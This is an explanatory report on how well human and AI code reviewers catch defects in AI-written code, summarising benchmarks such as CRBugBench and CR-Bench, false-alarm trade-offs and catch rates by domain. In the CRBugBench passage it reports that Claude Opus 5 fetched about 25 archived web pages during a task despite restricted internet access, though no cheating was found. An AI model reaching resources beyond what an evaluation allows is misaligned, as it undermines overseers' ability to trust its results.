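A study of more than 100,000 reviews from open-source projects, including Apache and the Linux kernel, found that expertise in the relevant part of the system was a good indicator of review quality. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, reports similar findings from Microsoft and Mozilla.

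Regular practice also helps. In the 2021 experiment, each step up in how often someone reviewed code, such as from monthly to weekly, was associated with about 2.6 times the odds of finding the vulnerability. A habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code had a similar effect. Years of professional experience made no significant difference in either experiment. For a risky change, a team should probably choose someone who reviews often and knows that part of the system over someone who is merely more senior.

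## How many defects AI reviewers catch, alone and beside a human

In a test on 1,000 open-source pull requests, the best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of the known bugs in its first five comments. It identified 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging the code. For a team that already has human reviewers, the second figure is the better guide to what an AI reviewer would add.

### A test built from old bugs

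*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, CRBugBench. Its bugs come from the histories of 98 popular GitHub projects. In half of the tasks, a reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, someone reported the bug after the merge and a later pull request fixed it.

To find the first kind, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads and removed comments that were very short, written by bots or rejected by the code's author. They sampled 90 of the remaining threads per project and had a language model discard those about style, naming or tests, which left 865 bugs. For the second kind, they started with 195,075 merged fixes, took a sample of those with a proper bug report, and used the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix to the change that introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.8 then removed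 cases where that change had only tidied the faulty lines. A final check of the bug reports left 689 bugs. The researchers examined 40 of the final bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects a reviewer could have found.

Each AI reviewer received the repository as it stood before the change, along with the change and its title and description. Nobody told it that there was a bug. It listed its findings, most serious first, and three models from different companies voted on whether any finding described the known bug. The researchers restricted internet access to stop reviewers from looking up the later fix. The restriction was apparently incomplete, because Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages during one task, but an AI-assisted check of the logs found no cheating.

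| Model | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Average | Average, first finding only | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 |

The first three columns of percentages count a bug as found if it is among the top five findings. By that measure, the best result rose by 24 percentage points between the February and July 2026 models. But much of the gain came from longer lists. Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as many findings as Opus 4.6, and the share of bugs named in the first finding rose by only 6 points. Each task has one known bug, and nobody checked whether the other findings were real, so the longer lists may contain more false alarms.

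A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, found 78% as many bugs for 21% of the price.

The researchers built another 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company. Results were up to 25.5% lower there than on the public projects, probably meaning percentage points, since the paper reports its other differences that way. The private repositories averaged over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the public projects. Fewer of their bugs were visible in the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes (22.8%, compared with 46.1%), but this explains only a fifth of the drop in results. Some of the rest may be due to specialised knowledge that the models lacked. The models may also have seen the public projects in training, whereas the private code was certainly new to them. A company with a large private codebase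 should therefore expect a lower catch rate than the public one until it has run its own test.

### Which bugs the AI reviewers missed

Yang and colleagues pooled the results of all their models and used a regression to separate the effects of several features of the change and the bug. The last column below applies each effect to the catch rate of a hypothetical AI reviewer that normally catches 70% of defects.

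| Feature | Odds of finding the bug multiplied by | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change (one standard deviation more lines, on a log scale) | 0.59 | 58% |
| More kinds of change at once, such as code, tests and configuration | 0.80 | 65% |
| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 55% |
| The bug is not visible in the diff | 0.38 | 47% |
| The bug is of low or medium severity | 0.52 | 55% |
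| The bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.45 | 51% |

Programming language and repository size made no significant difference once the regression controlled for the other factors. These results are associations, so splitting a large pull request in two might help less than the first row suggests.

The result for bug fixes is a concern because people tend to approve small fixes with little scrutiny. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model gives more weight to whether the fix works than to what else it might break.

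The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8%. What the author had written could also mislead them. In a pull request for Selenium, a tool that automates web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A coding agent usually supplies a confident description with its draft, which may mislead its reviewer in the same way.

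### What a second reviewer adds

According to Yang and colleagues, people alone caught 50% of the public bugs, Opus 5 alone caught 71.9%, and the two together caught 82.1%. The test included 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that people had missed, so the human figure had to be 50% and doesn't measure how well people review. With a split of 700 and 300, it would have been 70%. The researchers note that they found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, but that count leaves out every bug nobody has noticed yet.

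The figure that tells a team something is the 64.2% that Opus 5 found among the bugs people had missed:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

If the bugs people miss were no harder for Opus 5 than the ones they catch, it would have found 71.9% of them, and the combined catch rate would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.719, or 86%. The actual rate is four points lower because people and the model tend to miss some of the same bugs.

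The same calculation works for any two reviewers:

combined catch rate = c₁ + (1 − c₁) × c₂ₘ

where c₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and c₂ₘ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the defects that the first one missed. The second reviewer's overall catch rate does not appear in the formula, and it can be a poor guide to which tool to buy. Suppose the invented team, whose people catch 56 of 80 defects, is choosing between two AI reviewers:

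| AI reviewer | Catches overall | Of the 56 that people catch | Of the 24 that people miss | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 56 (70%) | 50 | 6 (25%) | 62 (78%) |
| Tool B | 40 (50%) | 22 | 18 (75%) | 74 (93%) |

Tool A would rank higher in a table of catch rates, but it mostly catches defects that human reviewers would have caught anyway. Tool B catches three times as many of the defects that human reviewers miss. A team can find out which kind of tool it has by running the AI reviewer on the missed defects in its audit sample, using the code as it stood when people approved it.

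On CRBugBench, people did relatively better on bugs that make code hard to maintain, while the models did relatively better on severe bugs and on reliability. This suggests that the bugs caught by a person and a model should overlap less than those caught by two similar reviewers.

False alarms also add up. Suppose the invented team chooses a third tool, which catches half of the 24 defects that people miss and sends back 10% of the 828 sound changes that people approve. The catch rate rises from 70% to 85%, and 12 defects get through instead of 24. But sound changes sent back rise from 92 to 175, or about seven extra for each extra defect caught. That is still fewer than the 15 extra per defect sent back by the stricter group of human reviewers considered earlier.

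The formula assumes that people review as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one. The human reviewers in CRBugBench had not seen Opus 5's comments. If reviewers read the AI's comments first, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the combined rate could be well below the formula's result.

### Naming a defect without stopping it

CRBugBench counts a bug as found when the reviewer names it, even if the reviewer would not have blocked the change. Here, a catch requires the reviewer to name the bug and block the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, the source of the earlier Claude Haiku example, shows how much difference the blocking requirement can make.

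In that experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, at three effort settings. Various public coding agents had written the patches, and all had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches, the lowest share, and Haiku at low effort accepted 78%, the highest.

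The nine combinations of model and effort produced 495 reviews of wrong patches. The reviewer named the defect in 257 of these (52%) but still approved the patch in 111 of those 257. Only the remaining 146 reviews (29%) count as catches, so counting every review that named the defect would have raised the catch rate from 29% to 52%. Language models scored the reviews and no person validated the scores, but an error large enough to close that gap seems unlikely.

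Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 patches, a model judged that the original issue did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. It judged that the issue clearly required the behaviour for only six, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. Six patches are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but they suggest that 45% overstates how often Opus accepts a patch that clearly breaks its specification.

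A team therefore learns more from an AI reviewer's comments than from its verdict. A team that uses the reviewer to gate merges could write down which kinds of finding block a merge and apply that rule to the comments, instead of relying on the model's verdict.

Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, so most of its improvement came between low and medium. Haiku was still improving at high effort, where it accepted 51%. A Haiku review cost under one cent, compared with 12 cents for Opus.

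Recalling the official fix did not seem to help Opus. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when its reasoning drew on how Django's developers had fixed the issue, and 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it recalled, but those issues could also have been harder to review.

### Checking a model's own work

If the same model writes a change and reviews it, a misunderstanding in the draft may reappear in the review. The Django experiment cannot test this because its patches came from many different agents. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return either the draft or a corrected version as the final program.

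The study reports how many failing drafts each reviewer repaired and how many working ones it broke. Dividing these by the number of failing and working drafts gives rough equivalents of c and f:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 71.6% → 84.5% |
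| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second look. Claude repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's failures but only 30% of its own. GPT-5.5 also repaired only 30% of Claude's failures, so Claude's low rate on its own code probably isn't due to a blind spot. Claude was the stronger writer, and its few remaining failures were probably harder to repair.

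Claude was the better reviewer of GPT's drafts but had no such lead on its own drafts, a slight sign that a model reviewing its own work misses the same defects it missed when drafting. With only ten failing drafts, however, one more repair would raise the repair rate by ten percentage points. Some repairs were also trivial, including one in which Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

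The bottom row shows the risk of letting a reviewer rewrite code. GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs to repair three, in one case by replacing a sound method with one that failed. If it had only been able to comment, most of those 13 would have been false alarms for someone to dismiss. Xiang and colleagues suggest that, before writing any code, the reviewer should have to decide whether to intervene.

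Contest problems come with complete specifications, but many defects in real projects involve something that nobody wrote down. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied such defects in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, consists of 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request did what its author intended but introduced a defect, and the second fixed that defect, typically about three months later. In one pair, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises a Python environment. The new method failed for environments made by the package manager conda, and the problem surfaced 23 days later.

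The researchers gave eleven models the first task with no hint of the later defect, then ran the tests from both pull requests. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, those models fixed it 91.2% of the time, which suggests that they could repair these defects but mostly failed to notice them.

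Three models then reviewed and corrected their own work, using the review command in their usual coding tool. The share of Opus 5's working solutions that avoided the defect rose from 32% to 52% after the review, but the share of tasks with a working solution fell from 77.8% to 68.4% because the corrections broke other things. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the defect in 34% of its working solutions, up from 22%, but its share of tasks with a working solution fell by nearly 15 points. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to think about unstated edge cases while writing the code worked better and lowered that share by only 2 points, although the same request lowered Claude Sonnet 5's share by about 15 points.

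The benchmark contains only tasks on which a human author had already made a mistake, so these percentages are not defect rates for drafts in general. A hidden test may also reject a solution that avoids the problem in an unexpected way. Because no other model reviewed the same drafts, the benchmark cannot show whether another company's model would have caught more defects.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built OpenAI's code reviewer, report some evidence from daily use in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The same underlying model writes and reviews code. The reviewer found a larger share of known issues in human-written code than in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the gap widened when it had less time to reason. On pull requests written entirely by Codex, authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments, compared with 53% on human-written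 ones.

Shared blind spots could explain this result, but Codex's mistakes may also be harder for any reviewer to see. An earlier AI reviewer had raised each known issue and a person had confirmed it, so the test left out anything that models had always missed. If the invented team can afford a second model, using it to review the first model's code is a sensible precaution, but the evidence better supports choosing the strongest reviewer available.

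### False alarms

CRBugBench does not penalize false objections, so an AI reviewer that objected to everything would score very well if it could fit its objections into five comments. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured both how often models accept faulty code and how often they reject correct code. They took over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met its requirement. They asked for a yes or no, and sometimes also for an explanation and a corrected version.

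On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs and accepted four faulty ones when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain and repair any fault, it rejected 120 correct programs and accepted no faulty ones, so it caught four more faulty programs but raised 77 more false alarms. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught three more faulty programs and raised 16 more false alarms.

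In nearly half of the false alarms that came with an explanation, the model reported faulty logic. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a team cannot get rid of false alarms just by telling the reviewer to ignore style.

These models are old, and newer ones reject correct code far less often. In the Django experiment, Opus 5.5 rejected 2 of 35 correct patches at every effort setting, and the worst result was Haiku's 7 of 35 at medium effort. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches across all settings, 18 were not really mistakes, because they pointed to a real defect that the official fix also had. The effect of asking for repairs may persist in newer models, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited every clean pull request when Wynter told it to fix any problems it found.

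OpenAI chose to miss some bugs so that developers would keep reading the comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a noisy reviewer, and that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a comment takes a developer 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the defect would take two hours to repair after the merge, the comment is worth making when the probability that the defect is real is at least 21%. If the repair would take only 15 minutes, the probability must be at least 86%. An AI reviewer that follows this rule will leave many possible small defects unreported, which may be one reason why the models in CRBugBench found fewer of the less severe bugs.

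The right setting therefore depends on the code. OpenAI lets developers use written instructions to set it anywhere from reporting only definite breakages to reporting every suspicion. Asking for more findings can catch more bugs while adding little to read. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to be comprehensive, the share of bugs identified in its top five findings rose by 5.3 percentage points, while its average list grew from about three findings to between four and five. Opus 5's list grew from about six findings to ten, but its top-five score did not improve.

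OpenAI found that GPT-5 both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the diff.

### Whether people can stop reviewing

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI reviewers should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He gives three reasons. First, AI reviewers can do everything that code review is for, including spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. Second, human review of AI-written code gives only an appearance of safety, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, and they cannot keep up with the volume. Third, as AI reviewers improve, people catch too few additional defects to justify their time. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that a named person must legally answer for.

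His point about volume is well supported. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled and a third of pull requests ended up with no human review. The claim that human review gives no real assurance goes further than the evidence. People in experiments missed many planted defects, but nobody has measured how many defects human reviewers catch in full pull requests written by current coding agents.

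Monperrus supports the claim about defect detection mainly with benchmark scores for writing code and studies that compare AI comments with human ones, neither of which measures a catch rate. CRBugBench does measure catch rates, and its results partly support him. A project choosing between Opus 5 and the human reviewers in that data would catch more of the known bugs with Opus 5, and probably more of the severe ones.

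But most projects can use both. Of the 1,000 public bugs, Opus 5 missed 281, and people had caught 102 of those. Treated as second reviewers, people therefore caught 36% of what the model missed. Whether that is worth their time depends on how much harm the defects would do. It may not be for a typo in an internal tool, but dropping human review of a payment system would mean losing the chance to catch about a third of the defects the model misses. People probably add more on private code, where the models did much worse. The 36% also depends on the even split between the two kinds of bug, and it comes from reviews that mostly predate the current surge in AI-drafted changes, so tired reviewers today may add less.

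Monperrus accepts that models can silently approve a defective change, and proposes requiring unanimous approval from several independent reviewers, perhaps based on different models. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-5.6 Sol merge three separate reviews into one list. The average share of bugs named in the top five rose from 57.3% to 60.8% when all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 59.8% when they came from three different models, so mixing models brought no advantage. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as a single review. Requiring unanimous approval might catch more bugs than a merged list does, but it would also let any one reviewer block a sound change. Three reviewers that each wrongly reject 6% of sound changes could together reject up to 18%.

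Yang and colleagues conclude that unattended merging is justified only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. Monperrus would also keep people for risky changes, but he disagrees with them about the large middle group of ordinary features and fixes, which he would leave to AI reviewers. For those, the best AI reviewer missed 28% of the known bugs in public code, and bug fixes were among the changes where the models did worst.

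## How defects and catch rates differ by domain

The invented team's catch rate of 70% is an average over four domains whose rates differ a lot: the user interface, booking rules, access control, and database migrations, which change how the database stores existing data.

| Invented team | Changes | Defective (d) | Caught (c) | Escaped | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | 400 | 20 (5%) | 16 (80%) | 4 | 1% |
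| Booking rules | 300 | 30 (10%) | 24 (80%) | 6 | 2% |
| Access control | 200 | 20 (10%) | 8 (40%) | 12 | 6% |
| Database migrations | 100 | 10 (10%) | 8 (80%) | 2 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 56 (70%) | 24 | 2.4% |

A domain can be risky because the coding agent writes worse drafts there, because reviewers miss more defects, or because the defects that escape review do more harm. Reviewers catch 80% of the defects in both the interface and the booking rules, but booking drafts are defective twice as often, so their escape rate is twice as high. Access control has the same draft defect rate as the booking rules, but its escape rate is three times as high because reviewers catch only 40% of the defects. Migrations have the same rates as the booking rules, but their escaped defects do more damage. A developer can correct a wrong booking rule in an afternoon, while a migration that deletes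 customers' phone numbers may be impossible to undo.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Clearer specifications or a stronger model would help with the booking rules. Access control needs reviewers who know what to look for, or a check that doesn't rely on someone noticing the fault. A backup before each migration makes a missed defect much less damaging, though it changes neither the defect rate (d) nor the catch rate (c).

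### Drawing the boundaries

A team can sort changes into domains by the part of the codebase they touch, the kind of change (such as a new feature or a bug fix) or the kind of defect they contain. Domains are useful only if software can assign each change to one before review, because the team will use the domain to decide how closely to check the change. The domains must also differ in draft defect rate, catch rate or the harm caused by escaped defects. Otherwise, splitting the changes only leaves less data for each group.

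Changes can't be sorted in advance by the kind of defect they contain, because nobody knows that a change lacks a permission check until someone notices. The kind of defect still helps to decide which defects to plant and to explain why a domain's catch rate is low.

Classifying changes by the part of the codebase they touch is the easiest method to automate. The hypothetical team could list the folders that handle logins and permissions, and count any change to a file in them as access control. This would miss a new booking page that should check the user's permissions but doesn't, because the change touches none of those folders. The team also needs a rule for changes that touch several domains. If it puts them in the strictest one, a permissions change won't get a light review just because it arrived with a new button.

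Sorting changes by kind often relies on the author's description, which can be misleading. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched 33,596 agent pull requests for terms such as "injection", "race" and "bypass", and found 1,047. A Gemini model then classified only 675 of these as security-related, based on their titles and descriptions. A keyword rule alone would have put many ordinary changes in the security domain. Labels based on descriptions will also miss changes whose authors didn't realise they affected security, and those may need the closest review.

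For the second test, a team can start from differences that others have already measured. Separating bug fixes from new features is more promising than separating changes by programming language. AI reviewers in the CRBugBench study had about half the odds of finding a bug in a fix as in a new feature, and a team can often identify fixes automatically from linked bug reports. Programming language is a poor first choice because it made no significant difference to the same reviewers.

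Differences in defect rates between groups may come from differences in the size of their code changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) counted the new warnings that a code scanner raised on agents' merged bug fixes. Fixes by the agent Cursor averaged 8.3 warnings and those by OpenAI Codex averaged 0.5. But a single Cursor pull request accounted for 233 of that agent's 331 warnings, and the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant once the researchers divided by the number of lines changed. If the invented team's booking changes are longer than its interface changes, a limit on size might help more than a separate domain.

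### When the mix of changes shifts

Suppose the invented team finishes a long project on customer permissions, and most of its next 1,000 changes are for other work. Its reviewers also get busier, and they catch a smaller share of the defects in every domain.

| Invented team | Before: caught / defective | c | After: caught / defective | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | 16 / 20 | 80% | 15 / 20 | 75% |
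| Booking rules | 24 / 30 | 80% | 33 / 44 | 75% |
| Access control | 8 / 20 | 40% | 1 / 4 | 25% |
| Database migrations | 8 / 10 | 80% | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| All | 56 / 80 | 70% | 58 / 80 | 72.5% |

The overall catch rate rises even though the rate in every domain falls, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because access control, where reviewers catch the smallest share of defects, used to contain 20 of the 80 defective changes and now contains four.

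To see how the reviewers themselves have changed, the team can apply the new rates to the old mix:

(20 × 75% + 30 × 75% + 20 × 25% + 10 × 75%) / 80 = 50 / 80 = 62.5%

On equal terms, the catch rate has therefore dropped from 70% to 62.5%. Escapes fell from 24 to 22, so the software is no worse for now, but if the permissions work came back, 30 defects would get through.

Trials with planted defects have the same problem, so the team should either use the same mix of defects in every trial or compare one domain at a time.

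### How drafts differ

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest overview of defects in AI drafts. The updated version covers 126 studies published up to June 2026. Functional bugs, meaning code that does the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs appear in 59%, syntax errors in 48%, and system bugs, which involve memory, files, configuration and the like, in under 30%. Database bugs appear in only one or two studies, as do access and permission bugs.

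These figures are shares of studies, so they depend heavily on what researchers chose to examine. Half of the studies used existing datasets such as HumanEval, whose short Python exercises have no database to migrate and no users with different permissions. Such tasks would likely produce a low figure for database bugs even if agents were very bad at migrations.

The category names can also mislead. The survey's example of an access bug is a generated program that crashes because it lacks a permission it needs. The invented team worries about the opposite, a program that gives access to someone who shouldn't have it. The most common stability bugs concern maintainability, which is mostly a matter of style.

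Many of the results are also old. The newest Claude model the survey names is 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude models appear in fewer than 10% of the studies, compared with 85% for OpenAI's GPT models. The syntax error figure is probably the most outdated, since coding agents now usually run their code before submitting it.

#### Security-related changes

Gao and colleagues left out studies that focus on security, but Rabbi and colleagues studied security directly. They ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for insecure patterns, on the code before and after each of their 675 security-related pull requests, which were written by the agents OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data run to August 2025.

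Of the pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one warning. The most common warning was for inefficient regular expressions, search patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow, with 306 warnings (36% of the total). Of these, 289 came from rejected Copilot pull requests, only 15 of which had any warnings. Because a few very bad drafts can account for most of the warnings, counting the changes with at least one warning is a better way to compare domains.

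Review did little to filter out the changes with warnings. Among decided pull requests, projects merged 51 of the 80 with a warning (64%) and 303 of the 493 without one (61%). If every warning were a real defect and there were no other defects, approval would have given no evidence that a change was sound. But many of the warnings may be harmless, and reviewers may have rightly dismissed some of them. The requester's past success and the project's usual merge rate also strongly predicted whether a change was merged.

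The researchers did not scan ordinary pull requests for comparison, so we can't conclude from the 15.4% figure that agents do worse on security work than on other work. A scanner that looks for insecure patterns is also unlikely to detect a missing permission check, and the true draft defect rate could be higher or lower than 15.4%.

#### Bug fixes

Cynthia and colleagues ran the SonarQube scanner on 1,210 merged bug fixes by the same five agents, all in Python projects. About 16% of the fixes added at least one warning. Of the 1,190 warnings, 1,059 were about maintainability, 83 flagged security-sensitive code for review, and 48 were about bugs.

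SonarQube gave 41 of those 48 bugs its highest severity. Nearly half of the 48 were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which usually crash as soon as the program reaches them, so a test that ran the line would have exposed the fault. SonarQube does not check whether a fix does what it is supposed to do, so it raises no warning when an agent implements the wrong rule in clean code. The small number of bugs is therefore weak evidence that the drafts were sound.

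Rejections are no better as a measure of defects. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked at 8,106 agent bug fixes in a dataset released in November 2025. Projects had merged 65.0% of them, closed 26.1% without merging and left the rest open. The researchers read 326 of the closed ones to find out why they weren't merged.

In 22% of the sampled rejections, another pull request had already solved the problem. Only 39% were rejected for technical reasons, such as failing tests, an incorrect or incomplete fix, or a broken build. Incorrect or incomplete fixes made up 15% of the sample, which would be about 4% of all the agents' bug fixes if the sample is representative. That 4% is far below the 26.1% that a dashboard of rejections would show, but it leaves out any defect that a reviewer pointed out and the agent corrected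 before the merge.

Reasons for rejection varied by agent too. Projects merged 82% of Codex's fixes and 43% of Devin's, but more than half of the rejected Devin fixes in the sample were closed automatically after a period of inactivity. Devin's lower merge rate is therefore partly due to a lack of follow-up and is not a reliable measure of the quality of its code.

#### A vendor's comparison by kind of issue

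CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) directly compares kinds of issues across 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship and 150 that did not.

| Kind of issue | AI pull requests compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| All issues | 1.7 times as many |
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 times |
| Error handling | nearly 2 times |
| Concurrency and dependencies | about 2 times |
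| Security | up to 2.74 times |
| Excessive reading and writing of data | about 8 times |

These ratios warrant a lot of caution. CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer, and it counted its own tool's findings under its own classification. The article gives no false-alarm rate, so the ratios may partly reflect more false alarms on AI code. CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request instead of per line, which would make the AI group look worse if its changes were longer. Because the company inferred authorship from visible signs, some of the "human" code may have come from a model.

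Even if the ratios are right, they do not show which domain gains the most defects. CodeRabbit reports few performance problems, so the eightfold increase in them could add fewer defects than the 75% increase in logic errors. Qi and colleagues' re-run of merged fixes is more reliable evidence on performance because they measured the programs directly.

The pull requests in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Companies have since replaced the models that wrote them, so a team should not use any of the percentages as its own draft defect rate.

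### Which defects reviewers miss

Braz and colleagues found that human reviewers notice a familiar fault such as an SQL injection far more often than a missing check on a number. Gao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who said that syntax errors in AI-generated code were easy to diagnose but that misunderstood instructions, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases were harder.

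Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench*, a benchmark for AI code reviewers that labels every defect by category, impact and severity. They started with SWE-bench's real issues from Python projects, traced the lines changed by each fix back to the pull request that introduced them, and kept only the issues that led to exactly one pull request. They then used a language model to remove bugs it classified as not preventable by review and to label the rest. This left 584 defects, including 174 based on SWE-bench Verified.

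In that first version, from March 2026, GPT-5.2 found 27.0% of the 174 defects when it reviewed each change once, and 32.8% when it then reread the change for anything it had missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test later that year with more models and three AI judges instead of one. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini did best, each finding about a third of the defects after rereading.

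| Group | Defects | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 174 | 33.0% | 33.7% |
| Category: control flow and logic | 144 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Category: interaction between components | 19 | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Impact: wrong or missing behaviour | 105 | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| Impact: reliability | 41 | 39.8% | 38.2% |
| Impact: compatibility | 13 | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Impact: usability | 13 | 25.6% | 30.8% |
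| Severity: high | 56 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Severity: medium | 105 | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Severity: low | 13 | 25.6% | 30.8% |

Catch rates differ most clearly by severity. Both models found nearly half of the high-severity defects but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Two weaker models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference by severity. The higher catch rate for reliability defects probably also reflects severity, because 26 of those 41 defects were high-severity.

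The category labels are much less informative, because 144 of the 174 defects are in one group. The set has two performance defects, one memory defect, and no security or concurrency defects. The first version reported that agents did especially well on performance and found no memory defects, and suggested that memory faults usually show up only when a program runs. That explanation may be true, but one or two cases are too few to support either finding.

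Like SZZ, the benchmark can't trace a defect to old lines when the fix only adds code. It therefore probably leaves out most defects caused by missing code, including missing permission checks in access control, and its results are little help in estimating how often AI reviewers would notice them.

#### Why the best agents found only a third

One of the defects is in the part of Django that changes database tables. When a developer removed an index, Django looked for any index on the same columns. If those columns also had a rule against duplicate values, it found two matches and crashed. To catch this, a reviewer had to think of a table with both an index and such a rule on the same columns. One of GPT-5.2's comments on the same pull request warned about versions of Python older than 2.7, and a human annotator classed the comment as noise.

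The reviewers had little to work with in such cases, because they saw the title, description and diff but could not open other files or run code. Bugs that aren't visible in the diff were also the hardest for AI reviewers in CRBugBench. Every defect in CR-Bench had already got past the project's own reviewers, since the benchmark starts from bugs reported after the merge, and some may have been nearly impossible to spot. The filter's instructions were mainly to check whether the fix repaired something that an earlier change had broken, which is easier to establish than whether a careful reviewer would have seen the defect.

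Scoring may lower the results a little further, because each pull request has one known defect and a reviewer that names a different real one gets no credit for detection. The three judges largely agreed on GPT-5.2, with estimates between 32.2% and 34.5%, but they are also models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority of three human experts on 72% of 60 sampled comments.

Newer reviewers with better tools have exceeded the one-third catch rate. In CRBugBench, where Claude Opus 5 could search the repository and run code, it found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed. The benchmarks contain different bugs, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly, but a team choosing a reviewer today should not assume that it will miss two-thirds of such defects. The link with severity seems more durable, because CRBugBench also found that low- and medium-severity bugs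 were harder to catch, with different models and projects.

CR-Bench-v2 also shows why a team shouldn't judge a reviewer by how helpful its comments seem, since helpful comments don't reveal the defects it missed. The judges rated 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, as useful, but the tool identified only 8.1% of the known defects.

### Which differences to test first

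A team can plan for some differences in catch rates before it runs its own trial. Human and AI reviewers both catch some defects far more often than others, and strong AI reviewers catch severe defects more often than mild ones. Severity can't define a domain, because nobody knows how severe a defect is until someone has found it, but it affects how to interpret an average catch rate. If an AI reviewer misses mostly minor defects, the average understates how useful it is.

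Reviewers may also do badly where the typical fault is something missing, as it often is in access control. Braz and colleagues' result for the missing check supports this, although it comes from one piece of human-written code. The invented team's 40% would therefore not be very surprising, but the team should still measure it before basing a rule on it.

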